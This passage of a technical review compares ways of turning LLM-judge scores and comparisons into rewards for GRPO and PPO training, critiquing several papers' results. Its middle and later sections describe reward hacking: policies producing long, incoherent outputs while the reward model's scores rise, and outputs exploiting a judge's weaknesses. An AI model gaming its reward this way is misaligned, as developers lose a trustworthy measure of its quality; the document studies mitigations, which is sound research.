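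In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use unseeded knockout tournaments and repeat them with new random draws. An output earns one point for every round it wins. In a single tournament of eight, the second-best output has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and scoring nothing, so the repeats should make the ranking fairer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research reports and measured quality on Deep Research Bench, which an LLM judge scores. The training times in the table are for the first pass through the data.

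| Source of reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training time (hours) | Score after one pass | Score after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores (average of five methods) | 8 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| 1 tournament | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| 2 tournaments | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| 3 tournaments | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| 4 tournaments | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

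Scores didn't consistently improve with more tournaments, even though more tournaments should produce more accurate rankings. Using three tournaments gave the best score after one pass and the worst after two. Yang and colleagues suggest that different designs suit different stages of training. Chance is a simpler explanation, since every score comes from a single training run. If chance can move a score by several points, these results don't show that tournaments beat all-pairs comparison.

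The evidence that comparisons beat separate scores is stronger, though not uniform. After two passes, six of the ten tournament designs beat the best of the five scoring methods, which reached 50.7. The researchers also had a different Qwen model, which played no part in training, judge the policies from the first pass. It gave the tournament policies between 38.6 and 43.1, the all-pairs policy 35.5 and the best scoring method 33.5. The three-tournament design came third of the four this time, another sign that the differences between designs are unreliable.

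The table also shows that training time depends on more than the number of judge calls. A tournament takes fewer calls than scoring eight outputs separately, but training with tournaments took five times as long because each call has to cover two long reports and each round has to wait for the results of the previous one.

### Sorting outputs with an ordered set of anchors

When a judge compares an output with several anchors one at a time, some of the work is unnecessary. If the anchors already have an order, an output that beats the third-best anchor should also beat the fourth. *RankBuffer* (2026) uses this idea to reduce the number of calls:

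1. The judge reads all the anchors for a prompt, ordered from worst to best, together with one new output, and names the position where the output belongs. This takes one call per output, and the calls can run in parallel.
2. If two or more outputs land between the same anchors, the judge ranks them against each other in one further call.
3. The combined order determines the rewards, which are evenly spaced from −1 for the worst output in the group to 1 for the best.

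For a group of eight, this takes eight to 12 calls. The anchors have a different role here than in Wang and colleagues' method. They help the judge sort the group, but the reward depends only on an output's position among the other new outputs, not on how many anchors it beats.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts from Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers to each prompt. Four of the seven served as the starting anchors. The researchers also ran their own versions of the competing methods with the same policy and judge. The last column below is the average over AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard v2, WildBench v2 and WritingBench.

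| Source of reward | Judge calls (thousands) | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, standard GRPO | 31 | 72.73 | 53.06 |
| Wins over seven fixed Nectar answers | 219 | 71.74 | 51.61 |
| Three knockout tournaments | 84 | 80.75 | 56.82 |
| Ordered anchors | 37 | 82.80 | 57.27 |
| Seeded single elimination | 101 | 82.24 | 57.47 |
| Wins over every other output | 104 | 82.92 | 57.71 |

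Ordered anchors did about as well as the best alternatives with far fewer calls, but each call is longer because it includes the text of every anchor. Training with ordered anchors used 89 million judge tokens, about 3.5 times as many as separate scoring. The paper reports exactly the same total, 201 million, for the all-pairs method and the seven fixed anchors, even though the fixed anchors took twice as many calls, so at least one of the two figures is probably wrong.

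The judge uses the content of the anchors. When the researchers removed the anchors' text and left only their labels, the AlpacaEval 2 result fell from 82.80 to 51.93, well below standard GRPO. Without the second step, outputs between the same two anchors tied, and the four-benchmark average fell from 57.27 to 54.34.

The same Qwen model judged the outputs in training and on all four benchmarks. The ten-point lead over GRPO on AlpacaEval 2 therefore shows that ranking is a better way to train a policy to produce outputs this judge rates highly. The improvement may be smaller with other judges or with people. Yang and colleagues also used a second judge, and their results make it less likely that such gains are entirely specific to one judge. However, they tested tournaments, and both judges were Qwen models.

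### Choosing and updating the anchors

As the policy improves, its outputs may cluster above the best anchor, where the anchors no longer help to sort them. *RankBuffer* therefore adds and removes anchors. If some outputs rank above the best anchor or below the worst, it adds the most extreme one as an anchor, at most once per end in each pass through the data. If three or more outputs land between two neighbouring anchors, it adds a middle one. It removes an anchor if no output has landed next to it for three passes, unless that anchor is the best or the worst. The average set grew from four anchors to about 7.5 over four passes.

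The researchers tested these rules starting with either the Nectar answers or four of the policy's own outputs from the first pass as anchors. In the frozen versions, the anchors stopped changing after the first pass. The table shows the average over the four benchmarks.

| Starting anchors | Updated throughout | Frozen after the first pass |
|---|---|---|
| Nectar answers | 57.27 | 55.01 |
| The policy's own outputs | 55.34 | 56.54 |

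Updating helped when the anchors came from outside the policy and hurt when they were the policy's own outputs. By the end of the first pass, 71% of the anchors in the top tenth of the quality scale were new outputs that had ranked above all the existing anchors, which suggests that updating may have helped the outside anchors because the policy soon surpassed the Nectar answers. But a policy also surpasses its own early outputs, so by the same reasoning updating should have helped with those anchors too.

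Both differences may be largely chance. The paper includes a second method that compares all pairs and rewards outputs by their share of wins. It scored 56.38, while the nearly identical method in the table above scored 57.71. That 1.33-point gap is larger than the apparent harm from updating the policy's own anchors. The number of starting anchors had no consistent effect. Four worked better than two or seven when the anchors were Nectar answers, but worse than both when they were the policy's own outputs.

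The updating rules also carry a risk that these experiments don't address. An output that exploits a weakness of the judge may rank above the best anchor and join the set. The judge never rechecks the order of the stored anchors, and this output can't leave the set until another ranks above it.

### What a fixed or moving reference set does to the reward

If the reward is the share of fixed anchors that an output beats, it means the same thing throughout training. An output that scores 0.75 at the start would still score 0.75 at the end, apart from variation in the judge's verdicts. The average reward estimates the policy's win rate against the reference policy, so developers can use it to track progress as measured by the judge. However, once all outputs beat every anchor, they tie, and GRPO has no differences to learn from.

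If a judge compares outputs only with others in their own group, the reference set changes as the policy changes. The average reward stays the same however much the outputs improve, and an output that ranks first early in training might rank last later. Yang and colleagues therefore judge progress by benchmarks rather than by the reward curve.

Wang and colleagues argue that a moving reference set makes training less stable because the reference outputs improve along with the policy. This matters less under GRPO than their argument implies, since GRPO subtracts the group's average reward even when the anchors are fixed. An output that beats six of eight anchors has a positive advantage if the group averages four wins and a negative one if it averages seven. Their results don't clearly favour fixed anchors either. Without voting, comparing outputs with anchors did better on AlpacaEval 2 than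 comparing every pair of outputs when the reward model was the larger one (39.4% against 38.7%), but worse when it was the smaller one (35.8% against 36.4%).

The choice between fixed anchors and a group ranking matters more late in training. If the judge is biased towards long answers, fixed anchors limit the effect, because extra length stops increasing the reward once an answer beats every anchor. In a group ranking, the longest answer can keep ranking first however long the answers become, so only the KL penalty or some other constraint limits their growth. A group ranking also separates equally good outputs, so the policy learns from differences that are mostly noise.

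Fixed anchors can quickly become less useful for comparison as a policy improves, which may be why using wins over seven fixed Nectar answers produced worse results than scoring outputs separately in the *RankBuffer* experiments. This was not an exact replication of Wang and colleagues' method, because they hadn't specified a public reference policy and the researchers used Nectar answers instead. The policy's AlpacaEval 2 result also rose from 31% to over 70%, a much larger change than in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so many of its outputs probably beat all seven anchors well before training ended. Freezing the ordered anchors hurt results less because the judge still ranked outputs that landed above the top anchor.

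## Does discarding reward magnitudes improve training?

The ranking methods tested by Wang and colleagues and in *RankBuffer* also made different comparisons between outputs, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of ranking. A cleaner test keeps one reward model and changes only how its scores enter training.

Most tests of discarding reward magnitudes use GRPO, which standardises rewards within each group of outputs. This already removes the prompt's offset and the unit of measurement, as *SetGRPO* (2026) confirmed on fixed groups. *GradAlign* (2026) points out that when a group has only two outputs, standardising keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, so GRPO already uses only their order.

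In larger groups, ranking can still discard only the relative spacing of the scores. Suppose seven of eight outputs score from 3.0 down to 2.4 in steps of 0.1, and the eighth scores −2.0. GRPO gives the eighth output an advantage of −2.63 and the other seven small positive advantages, from 0.18 to 0.57. With evenly spaced ranks from −2 to 2, the best output gets 2 and three of the seven good outputs get negative advantages. GRPO's advantages are better if the eighth output really is terrible, but worse if its score is wrong.

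### Evenly spaced ranks under GRPO

Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO), the method that Choi and colleagues propose, makes exactly this replacement. In a group of G outputs, the output with rank ρ (1 for the best) gets the advantage

A = 2 − 4(ρ − 1)/(G − 1)

The rest of GRPO stays the same. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to summarise forum posts and to answer chat prompts. Each training step used 128 prompts, with eight outputs per prompt. Both methods used the same reward model in each comparison.

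GOPO's average reward was higher than GRPO's throughout training, on both training and held-out prompts. It reached GRPO's best held-out reward in about half the steps. Since a higher reward may only reflect reward hacking, the researchers also had GPT-5 compare the two policies' outputs at the same training step. GPT-5 picked a winner on each of five criteria, such as correctness and verbosity, and the output that won a majority of them won the comparison. The table averages the reported win rates over three sampling temperatures.

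| Policy | Summaries, all checkpoints | Summaries, final | Chat, all checkpoints | Chat, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55% | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53% | 51% | 53% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 56% | 53% | 57% |

GOPO won slightly more often than it lost in every setting. Choi and colleagues claim that it is guaranteed to tie or win no matter when training stops, but 22 of their 168 win rates are below 50%. They also trained the smallest model to follow instructions and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check constraints such as a ban on commas. GOPO's best checkpoints scored higher than GRPO's and came earlier in training, which is useful evidence because no LLM judge was involved.

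The most informative comparison is between policies with equal rewards. The early GOPO checkpoint that matched GRPO's best held-out reward won between 50% and 53% of the time against the final GRPO policy, so the two were about equally good at the same reward. Ranking seems to have made training faster without making the reward a better guide to quality.

### How much of the speed comes from larger steps?

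A policy can learn faster simply because each training step is larger. GRPO's advantages always have a mean square of 1. For GOPO's the mean square is

4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1))

which is 1.71 for G = 8. Choi and colleagues derive this formula themselves and show that the random part of the gradient, the direction in which training moves the policy, has a squared size proportional to it. Taking the square root, GOPO's advantages are about 1.31 times as large as GRPO's. The ratio falls as groups grow, but never below about 1.15.

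This excess comes from the choice of −2 and 2 as endpoints, not from ranking. If the ranks had run from −1.53 to 1.53, their mean square would have been 1.

The researchers cite the larger gradients as one reason GOPO learns faster, and they report that its KL divergence from the reference policy also grows faster. They don't control for this by shrinking the ranks, raising GRPO's learning rate or comparing the two policies at equal KL divergence. They do use a KL limit, but to set the number of steps for the larger models, which stop training once GOPO has moved them as far from the reference policy as it moved the smallest model in 500 steps. GRPO gets the same number of steps, so it probably ends closer to the reference policy.

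If progress were proportional to step size, steps 1.31 times as large would reach the same reward in 76% of the time. GOPO took about 50% of the time, so larger steps may not be the whole explanation. This calculation is rough and depends on the optimiser. Adam, a common choice for language models, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which would cancel most of the difference in step size. The larger advantages would still help GOPO, because with β unchanged they make the KL penalty about 24% weaker relative to the reward.

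### Ranks with the same step size

Niu, He and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *From Absolute to Relative*, apparently without intending to. For open-ended tasks, their method, Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), turns a reward model's scores into evenly spaced rewards from 1 for the best output to 0 for the worst. GRPO then standardises these rewards as usual, so the advantages have a mean square of 1 with or without ranking.

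They trained Qwen3-1.7B on writing tasks with two existing reward models, in groups of eight. The scores below are from WritingBench, which uses a language model trained to grade the outputs. Qwen3-1.7B scored 70.90 before this training.

| Reward model | Trained on scores | Trained on ranks of the same scores |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 72.88 | 73.64 |
| URM | 73.12 | 74.71 |

Training on ranks worked better than training on scores with both reward models and in all six of the benchmark's subject areas. The gains of 0.8 and 1.6 points are sizeable compared with the roughly two points that training on scores had added. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, these results are better evidence for ranking than GOPO's learning curves.

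Niu and colleagues also credit ranking for a third policy's score of 81.33. That policy was trained with their ranking reward model, which takes four outputs together and predicts their order instead of scoring each one alone. However, this reward model also had its own training data, made by having models of different sizes answer the same prompts, and it picked better writing than Skywork in a best-of-8 test before any policy was trained on it. The policy's lead of more than six points over the other ranked results therefore reflects a different source of judgements and can't show that discarding magnitudes helps.

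The same caution applies to mathematics, where GRPO's usual reward is only whether an answer is right. RLRR adds information by ranking correct answers above incorrect ones and using the ranking reward model, along with a preference for short answers, to determine the rest of the order. With a group size of eight, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average over eight mathematics benchmarks from 54.3 to 55.3. With a group size of 16, both methods averaged 55.4.

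As a control, Niu and colleagues kept correct answers above incorrect ones but randomized the order within each group.

| Method | Average over four mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 36.3 |
| Random order within correct and incorrect answers | 37.5 |
| Order from the ranking reward model | 38.0 |

About 70% of the gain appeared with a random order. One possible cause is a rule in RLRR that almost entirely removes negative advantages for correct answers and positive ones for incorrect answers. When all eight answers are correct, GRPO gets no training signal because their rewards are equal. With this rule, a random order makes some of the correct answers more likely and hardly any of them less likely. If the random-order control kept the rule, it would have gained useful training from these groups without any information about which correct answer was best.

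### When spacing carries information

The reason to rank is clearer when one reward combines measurements on different scales. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs for optimisation contests, where a program earns a numerical score on each of several hidden test cases. If scores span thousands of points on one case and tens on another, the first case determines almost all of their average. GRPO can't correct this because it standardises only the average.

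The RiVER method ranks the programs separately on each test case before combining the results. After training on 12 contest problems, two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters improved on contests of the same kind and gained an average of 2.4 and 3.5 percentage points on ordinary programming benchmarks. Training on raw scores also improved contest results, but the improvement didn't carry over to the other benchmarks. RiVER gives the best program an extra lead instead of spacing the ranks evenly, because many copies of a mediocre solution could otherwise influence training more than a single excellent one. Standardising the scores on each test case would also put them on a common scale, but would preserve their spacing.

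Other researchers deliberately widen the gaps between rewards. In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to imitate a larger one, using rewards from a network that learns to distinguish the small model's outputs from the larger model's. In about 8.5% of groups, the spread of this network's scores was less than 15% of the overall spread. Small errors can then change the order of the outputs, and dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies those errors. Ranking would not help with such groups, since it also gives trivial differences the same weight as large ones.

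Cui and colleagues therefore train the reward network with a penalty that pulls its scores for each group towards the spacing of a normal distribution, where gaps are wider at the top and bottom than in the middle. They then standardise the scores and raise their absolute values to a power above 1, which widens the outer gaps further. They report better results than the earlier method on several benchmarks, and they argue against using ranks alone because ranks lose information about margins. But the penalty's target for each output depends only on its rank in the group, so the better results may be stronger evidence against even spacing than for keeping the network's original magnitudes.

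### A reward between scores and ranks

Reward shaping, the general name for transforming a reward before training on it, includes methods that limit large scores without reducing them to ranks. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose one called Preference as Reward (PAR). For each prompt, the developer samples M outputs from the reference policy, scores them, and gives a new output with score r the reward

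(1/M) · Σ σ(r − r_m)

where r_m is the score of the m-th reference output. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each term is the probability that a rater prefers the new output to that reference output, so PAR's reward is the new output's expected win rate against the reference set.

To see how this relates to ranks, multiply all the scores by a factor k. As k grows, σ(k(r − r_m)) approaches 1 if the new output scores higher and 0 if it scores lower, and it stays at one half for a tie. PAR's reward then becomes the quantile reward. As k shrinks, the sigmoid becomes almost a straight line and the reward approaches

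1/2 + (k/4) · (r − average of the r_m)

which is the raw score, shifted and shrunk. PAR therefore lies between the two, and the spread of the reward model's scores determines which it resembles more.

Suppose four reference outputs score 0, 1, 2 and 3. New outputs scoring 2.1 and 2.9 both beat three of them, so both have a quantile reward of 0.75. PAR treats them differently unless the scores are very spread out:

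| Scores multiplied by | PAR reward for 2.1 | PAR reward for 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

An ordinal reward would be the same in every row, because multiplying the scores doesn't change their order. PAR preserves the order of outputs for a prompt but also uses the gaps between their scores, so its success is not evidence that magnitudes are useless.

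PAR had two close predecessors in 2024. Contrastive rewards subtract the reference outputs' average score from the new output's score, which is the straight-line case above, up to scale. The log-sigmoid transformation takes log σ(r − r_85), where r_85 is an estimate of the 85th percentile of the reference scores. Its inventors designed it to combine several reward models. The transformation flattens out for high scores but falls without limit for low ones, so a high score from one reward model can't easily make up for a low score from another.

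### What stopped PPO from collapsing?

Fu and colleagues ran their main comparison with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a training method older than GRPO. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and calculates advantages from the difference between actual and predicted rewards. The policy was a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on about 33,000 prompts. This experiment tested the trained policies, whereas Balashankar and colleagues' reward-hacking test compared only reward models.

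The table shows results after one pass through the data. The win rates are on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and the starting policy as the opponent. MT-Bench rates answers on a scale from 0 to 10.

| How scores became rewards | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.00 | 4.56 | 899 |
| Unshaped scores | 0.10 | 1.93 | 2,008 |
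| Standardised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03 | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.00 | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.56 | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Min–max | 66.98 | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.81 | 5.06 | 1,207 |

The policy collapsed when trained on the first three kinds of reward. Its outputs became long and sometimes incoherent while the reward model's scores kept rising. One reply about computer chips strung together phrases such as "celestial gardens". PAR did best, but min–max came within four points of it. Min–max subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range, so that rewards lie between 0 and 1. This preserves the relative spacing of the scores, so discarding magnitudes wasn't what prevented the collapse.

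Fu and colleagues conclude that rewards should be bounded. They also found that capping raw scores slowed reward hacking, and that lower caps worked better. Clipping also bounds the reward, but it produced the worst result in the table. The clipping limits follow the running mean, so they rise as the policy's scores rise, and the policy can keep increasing its reward by producing outputs with higher scores.

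The size of the rewards relative to the KL penalty better explains part of the pattern. At any moment, standardising and min–max both subtract one number and divide by another. They differ mainly in the divisor, which is the standard deviation for standardising and the range for min–max. If 33,000 scores follow a normal distribution, their range is about eight standard deviations, so min–max makes the rewards about eight times smaller than standardising does. The KL coefficient was 0.005 for every method, and shrinking the rewards eightfold has much the same effect on the policy as raising that coefficient eightfold.

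PAR also strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward, which may explain part of its lead over unshaped scores. With a single reference output, the sigmoid shrinks small differences in score to 1/4 of their unshaped size where an output scores the same as the reference, and to about 1/22 where it scores 3 points higher. The researchers' results support this explanation. When they raised the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 with unshaped scores, the policy's reward fell but its win rate rose. The benchmark table has no such run, so we can't tell from it how much of PAR's lead would remain if each method used its best KL coefficient.

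In a second pass through the data, the min–max policy's win rate declined, while PAR's stayed high. Min–max adds the same reward for each extra point of score, whereas PAR's reward levels off at high scores. Levelling off is useful because the highest scores were the least reliable. The reward model's predicted win rates matched DeepSeek-V3's verdicts fairly well up to about 80%, but less well above that. Levelling off can also remove useful distinctions. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) found that a simple cap reduced reward hacking but treated excellent and merely acceptable outputs alike, and sometimes did worse than no shaping.

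Fu and colleagues also give a theorem showing that bounded rewards limit the variance of what the critic has to predict. The limit is 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight PPO puts on later rewards. With their setting of γ = 0.999, the limit is a million, which is too high to explain the stability they observed.

PAR had little effect on the best win rate reached at any point in training. Its main advantage was that the policy stayed good for longer, so the developer didn't have to stop training at just the right moment.

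### Why centring matters for PAR

A bounded reward such as the sigmoid σ(r) works badly when typical scores are far from zero. Suppose the reward model's offset for a prompt gives typical outputs a score of 6. If no reference score is subtracted, σ(r) is about 0.998 for these outputs, and its slope is about 100 times smaller than at zero. Good and bad outputs then receive almost the same reward, so the policy learns little from that prompt.

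Subtracting a reference score moves typical outputs back to the steep part of the curve. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the centred versions of the sigmoid and a similar function had higher win rates than the uncentred ones. One reference output per prompt worked about as well as ten. With only one, PAR still distinguishes a narrow win from a wide one, which a quantile reward can't do.

These tests show that centring helps when a reward levels off. The main comparison left out contrastive rewards, which are centred but don't level off, so the tests don't show how well those rewards would have performed.

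### The smaller effect under GRPO

Fu and colleagues then compared PAR with unshaped scores on four models, using data from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset and GPT-5-nano as the judge. When trained with PPO on unshaped scores, two of the models collapsed and a third gradually declined. PAR prevented this in all three. To check the judge, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of outputs from a PPO run with PAR. One preferred the trained policy 70.0% of the time and the other 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%.

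With GRPO, there was much less reward hacking to prevent. Training the smaller Gemma model was stable with both unshaped scores and PAR, and both led to mild reward hacking late in training for the larger one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with unshaped scores, but ended near 62% with PAR. For Qwen3-4B, the final win rate was higher with unshaped scores, at about 84% compared with 81% for PAR.

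The researchers attribute the difference to PPO's critic, which large rewards destabilise. GRPO has no critic. Another reason may be that GRPO standardises rewards within each group. This undoes min–max scaling, which would therefore have no effect under GRPO. Standardising also limits advantages, so in a group of eight none can exceed √7, or about 2.65, however extreme the score.

Even PAR changes little. Take four outputs with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 0:

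| Reward | Advantages under GRPO |
|---|---|
| Unshaped scores | 1.07, 0.53, 0, −1.60 |
| PAR, reference score 3 | 1.08, 0.61, −0.13, −1.56 |
| PAR, reference score −3 | 0.62, 0.59, 0.52, −1.73 |

The last row represents a policy that has improved far beyond its reference output. PAR's rewards for the four outputs are all between 0.95 and 1, and in PPO such small differences would have little weight against the KL penalty. GRPO divides the differences by the rewards' small standard deviation, which restores them to full size and largely undoes the levelling off that protected the policy in PPO. PAR still squeezes the scores of the better outputs together, which may be why it helped Llama somewhat.

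### How much is left for ranking?

GRPO already centres and rescales the rewards, so any gain from ranking under GRPO must come from how ranking spaces the outputs. Niu and colleagues provide the best estimate of that gain, 0.8 to 1.6 points on WritingBench. GOPO's faster learning can't be attributed to spacing until someone repeats the comparison with smaller ranks or at equal KL divergence.

PPO leaves more room for improvement. A quantile reward is centred, because an average reference output scores about one half for every prompt. It is also bounded, and it stops rising once an output beats the whole reference set. Replacing unshaped scores with quantile rewards in PPO would probably help a lot, but PAR has the same three properties and keeps the margins. To find out whether ignoring the margins helps or hurts, researchers would have to compare PAR with quantile rewards directly, using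 the same reference outputs and a well-chosen KL coefficient for each. Fu and colleagues didn't include quantile rewards among their baselines.

Ranks within a group, as in GOPO and RLRR, are centred and bounded, but they don't level off at high rewards. The highest-scoring of eight outputs gets the full advantage even when all eight score far above anything the reference policy would write, a range where Fu and colleagues found the reward model least reliable.

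## Are comparisons more reliable than scores?

Methods that rank outputs by direct comparison assume that a judge makes fewer mistakes when it compares two outputs than when it scores each one separately. Psychologists studied whether this is true of people long before language models existed.

In 1927 Louis Thurstone proposed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time a person considers it, and that someone who compares two items picks the one that makes the stronger impression at that moment. The simplest version of his model, Case V, adds normally distributed noise of the same size to every comparison:

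P(i preferred to j) = Φ((w_i − w_j)/σ)

Here w_i and w_j are the qualities of the two items, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic function instead of Φ and gives a similar curve.

A person comparing two items can look at both and doesn't need a scale. Someone who scores a single item has to match it to a remembered scale, and people can do this for only a few levels. In experiments that the psychologist George Miller reviewed in 1956, listeners who heard tones one at a time could reliably identify only about six pitches. People can tell far more pitches apart when they hear two in succession. People also use scales differently, so a generous rater's 5 may be a strict rater's 3.

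### Tests on people

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with 100 people per task. They randomly assigned each person to score single items or to compare pairs. They converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had the higher score, and counted a tie as half an error.

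| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Pitches of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% |

Search results and taglines have no right answers, so for these tasks the table shows how often people disagreed with each other. Comparing did better than scoring in all seven tasks. It was also faster, partly because one comparison covers two items. But the advantage was smallest for taglines, the task most like judging a language model's writing.

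A score can carry more information than a choice between two items, so scoring can be the better method even if comparisons produce fewer errors. Shah and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the better method depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is and how widely the items vary in quality, but not on the number of items or judgements. Their bounds are too loose to give a practical threshold, but Thurstone's model gives one for two items of nearly equal quality. In that case, recording only the winner keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in a numerical difference with the same noise. Comparing is therefore better if the standard deviation of its noise is less than about 80% of that of the noise in the difference between two scores.

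### People judging language-model outputs

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people and GPT-3.5 rate answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also had them choose between pairs of the same answers, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then checked whether each choice agreed with the pair's ratings.

| Ratings and choice | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
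|---|---|---|
| Gave the same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Differed because one was a tie | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Favoured opposite answers | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The paper's main finding is that ratings and choices disagree about 60% of the time. If the two were unrelated, with the same proportions of ties and wins, they would agree by chance 33% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5. Most of the disagreements involve a tie, but even when neither verdict was a tie, people's ratings and choices favoured opposite answers about a third of the time.

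It isn't clear how often individuals contradicted themselves, because the ratings and choices may have come from different people. A later paper describes the annotators as the same, but Bansal and colleagues refer to "the annotators responsible for rankings" as if they were separate. Different people often disagree anyway. One person's choice matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie.

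Some of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons is systematic. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices between answers, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the picked answers with another model's, the reward model trained on choices improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings improved it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings. People seem to value somewhat different things when they compare than when they rate, so neither kind of judgment is a neutral test of the other.

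*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a cleaner test of agreement. It had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings on five aspects such as composition. The same experts rated and compared the same paintings. The researchers measured agreement by Kendall's W, which is 1 if all judges produce the same order and close to 0 if their orders are unrelated. It averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and comparisons did better in 14 of 15 groups of judgements. Each expert made 612 comparisons but only 50 ratings per aspect, which would favour comparisons, but the researchers report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements.

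People often judge the same pair of language-model outputs differently the second time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They kept their preference in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they had first called one response "much better" (74%) and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better" (59%). Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response. The sample is also small, and the study didn't include repeated scores, so it can't show whether scoring would have been more stable.

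### How random are an LLM judge's scores?

*ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) sampled eight outputs from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for each of 1,000 prompts. A larger Qwen model then scored every output 16 times on a scale from 1 to 10. With the 16 rounds treated as separate judges, the median Kendall's W was 0.614, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.59 between pairs of rounds. Some outputs received very low scores in one round and very high scores in another.

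Other judges have similar problems. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had several LLM judges score each response ten times and found that at least one score in five differed from the most common one. The scores also bunched near the top of the scale, which left many responses tied.

Patel and colleagues conjecture that stable training requires a W of at least 0.9. If the errors are independent, averaging six or seven scores per output should achieve that. For eight outputs, this would take about 50 calls, while comparing every pair once takes 28. The experiment didn't include comparisons, so it doesn't show which method would order the outputs better. Outputs sampled from one policy are often similar in quality, and a judge would also have difficulty comparing the close pairs.

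Ordinal Decomposition for Robust Policy Optimization (ODRPO) keeps the scores but changes how training uses them. It splits each score into yes-or-no thresholds (at least 2, at least 3, and so on up to 10). For each threshold, it standardises the yes-or-no results within the group of answers, as GRPO does, then adds up the standardised values across thresholds. This is meant to limit the effect of a small scoring error to the thresholds it crosses.

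Suppose a judge scores eight outputs 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2, and the 2 is a mistake. The table shows the gap between the 7s and the 2, divided by the gap between the 8s and the 7s.

| How scores become advantages | Relative distance of the outlier |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.0 |
| ODRPO, all thresholds weighted equally | 7.3 |
| ODRPO with Gini weights | 3.0 |
| ODRPO with Gini-Median weights | 1.8 |
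| Evenly spaced ranks, averaged over ties | 0.7 |

Splitting the score by itself makes this outlier more influential. Only one output fails the thresholds from 3 to 7, so the standard deviation at each of these thresholds is small, and dividing by it magnifies that output's failures. Weighting the thresholds fixes this. Gini weights favour thresholds that about half the group passes, and Gini-Median weights also reduce the influence of thresholds below the group's median score. Unlike ranking, ODRPO still uses the number of points between two outputs.

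With GRPO's standardisation, the best version of ODRPO raised the average over three benchmarks from 46.9% to 48.1% for one policy and from 44.2% to 44.9% for another. The results table has no error bars. The paper also highlights a 14.8% relative gain over MaxRL on FACTS, a test of factual accuracy. MaxRL divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. ODRPO raised MaxRL's score from 14.2% to 16.3%, but standard GRPO scored 19.0%.

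Patel and colleagues also reduced the noise by collecting up to 32 scores per output and using the most common one. This raised MaxRL's win rate on AlpacaEval from 53.2% to at most 54.6%. ODRPO reached 57.2% with one score per output and 59.8% with 32. Its lead over MaxRL didn't shrink as the extra scores reduced the noise, so its benefit may come mostly from how it spaces the rewards rather than from limiting noise.

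### Which judgements are easier to mislead?

Judges can make systematic errors as well as random ones. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether features such as a confident tone sway an LLM judge. They recorded which of two answers each of four Llama and Qwen judges preferred, then had an OpenAI model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, complex or flattering without changing its content.

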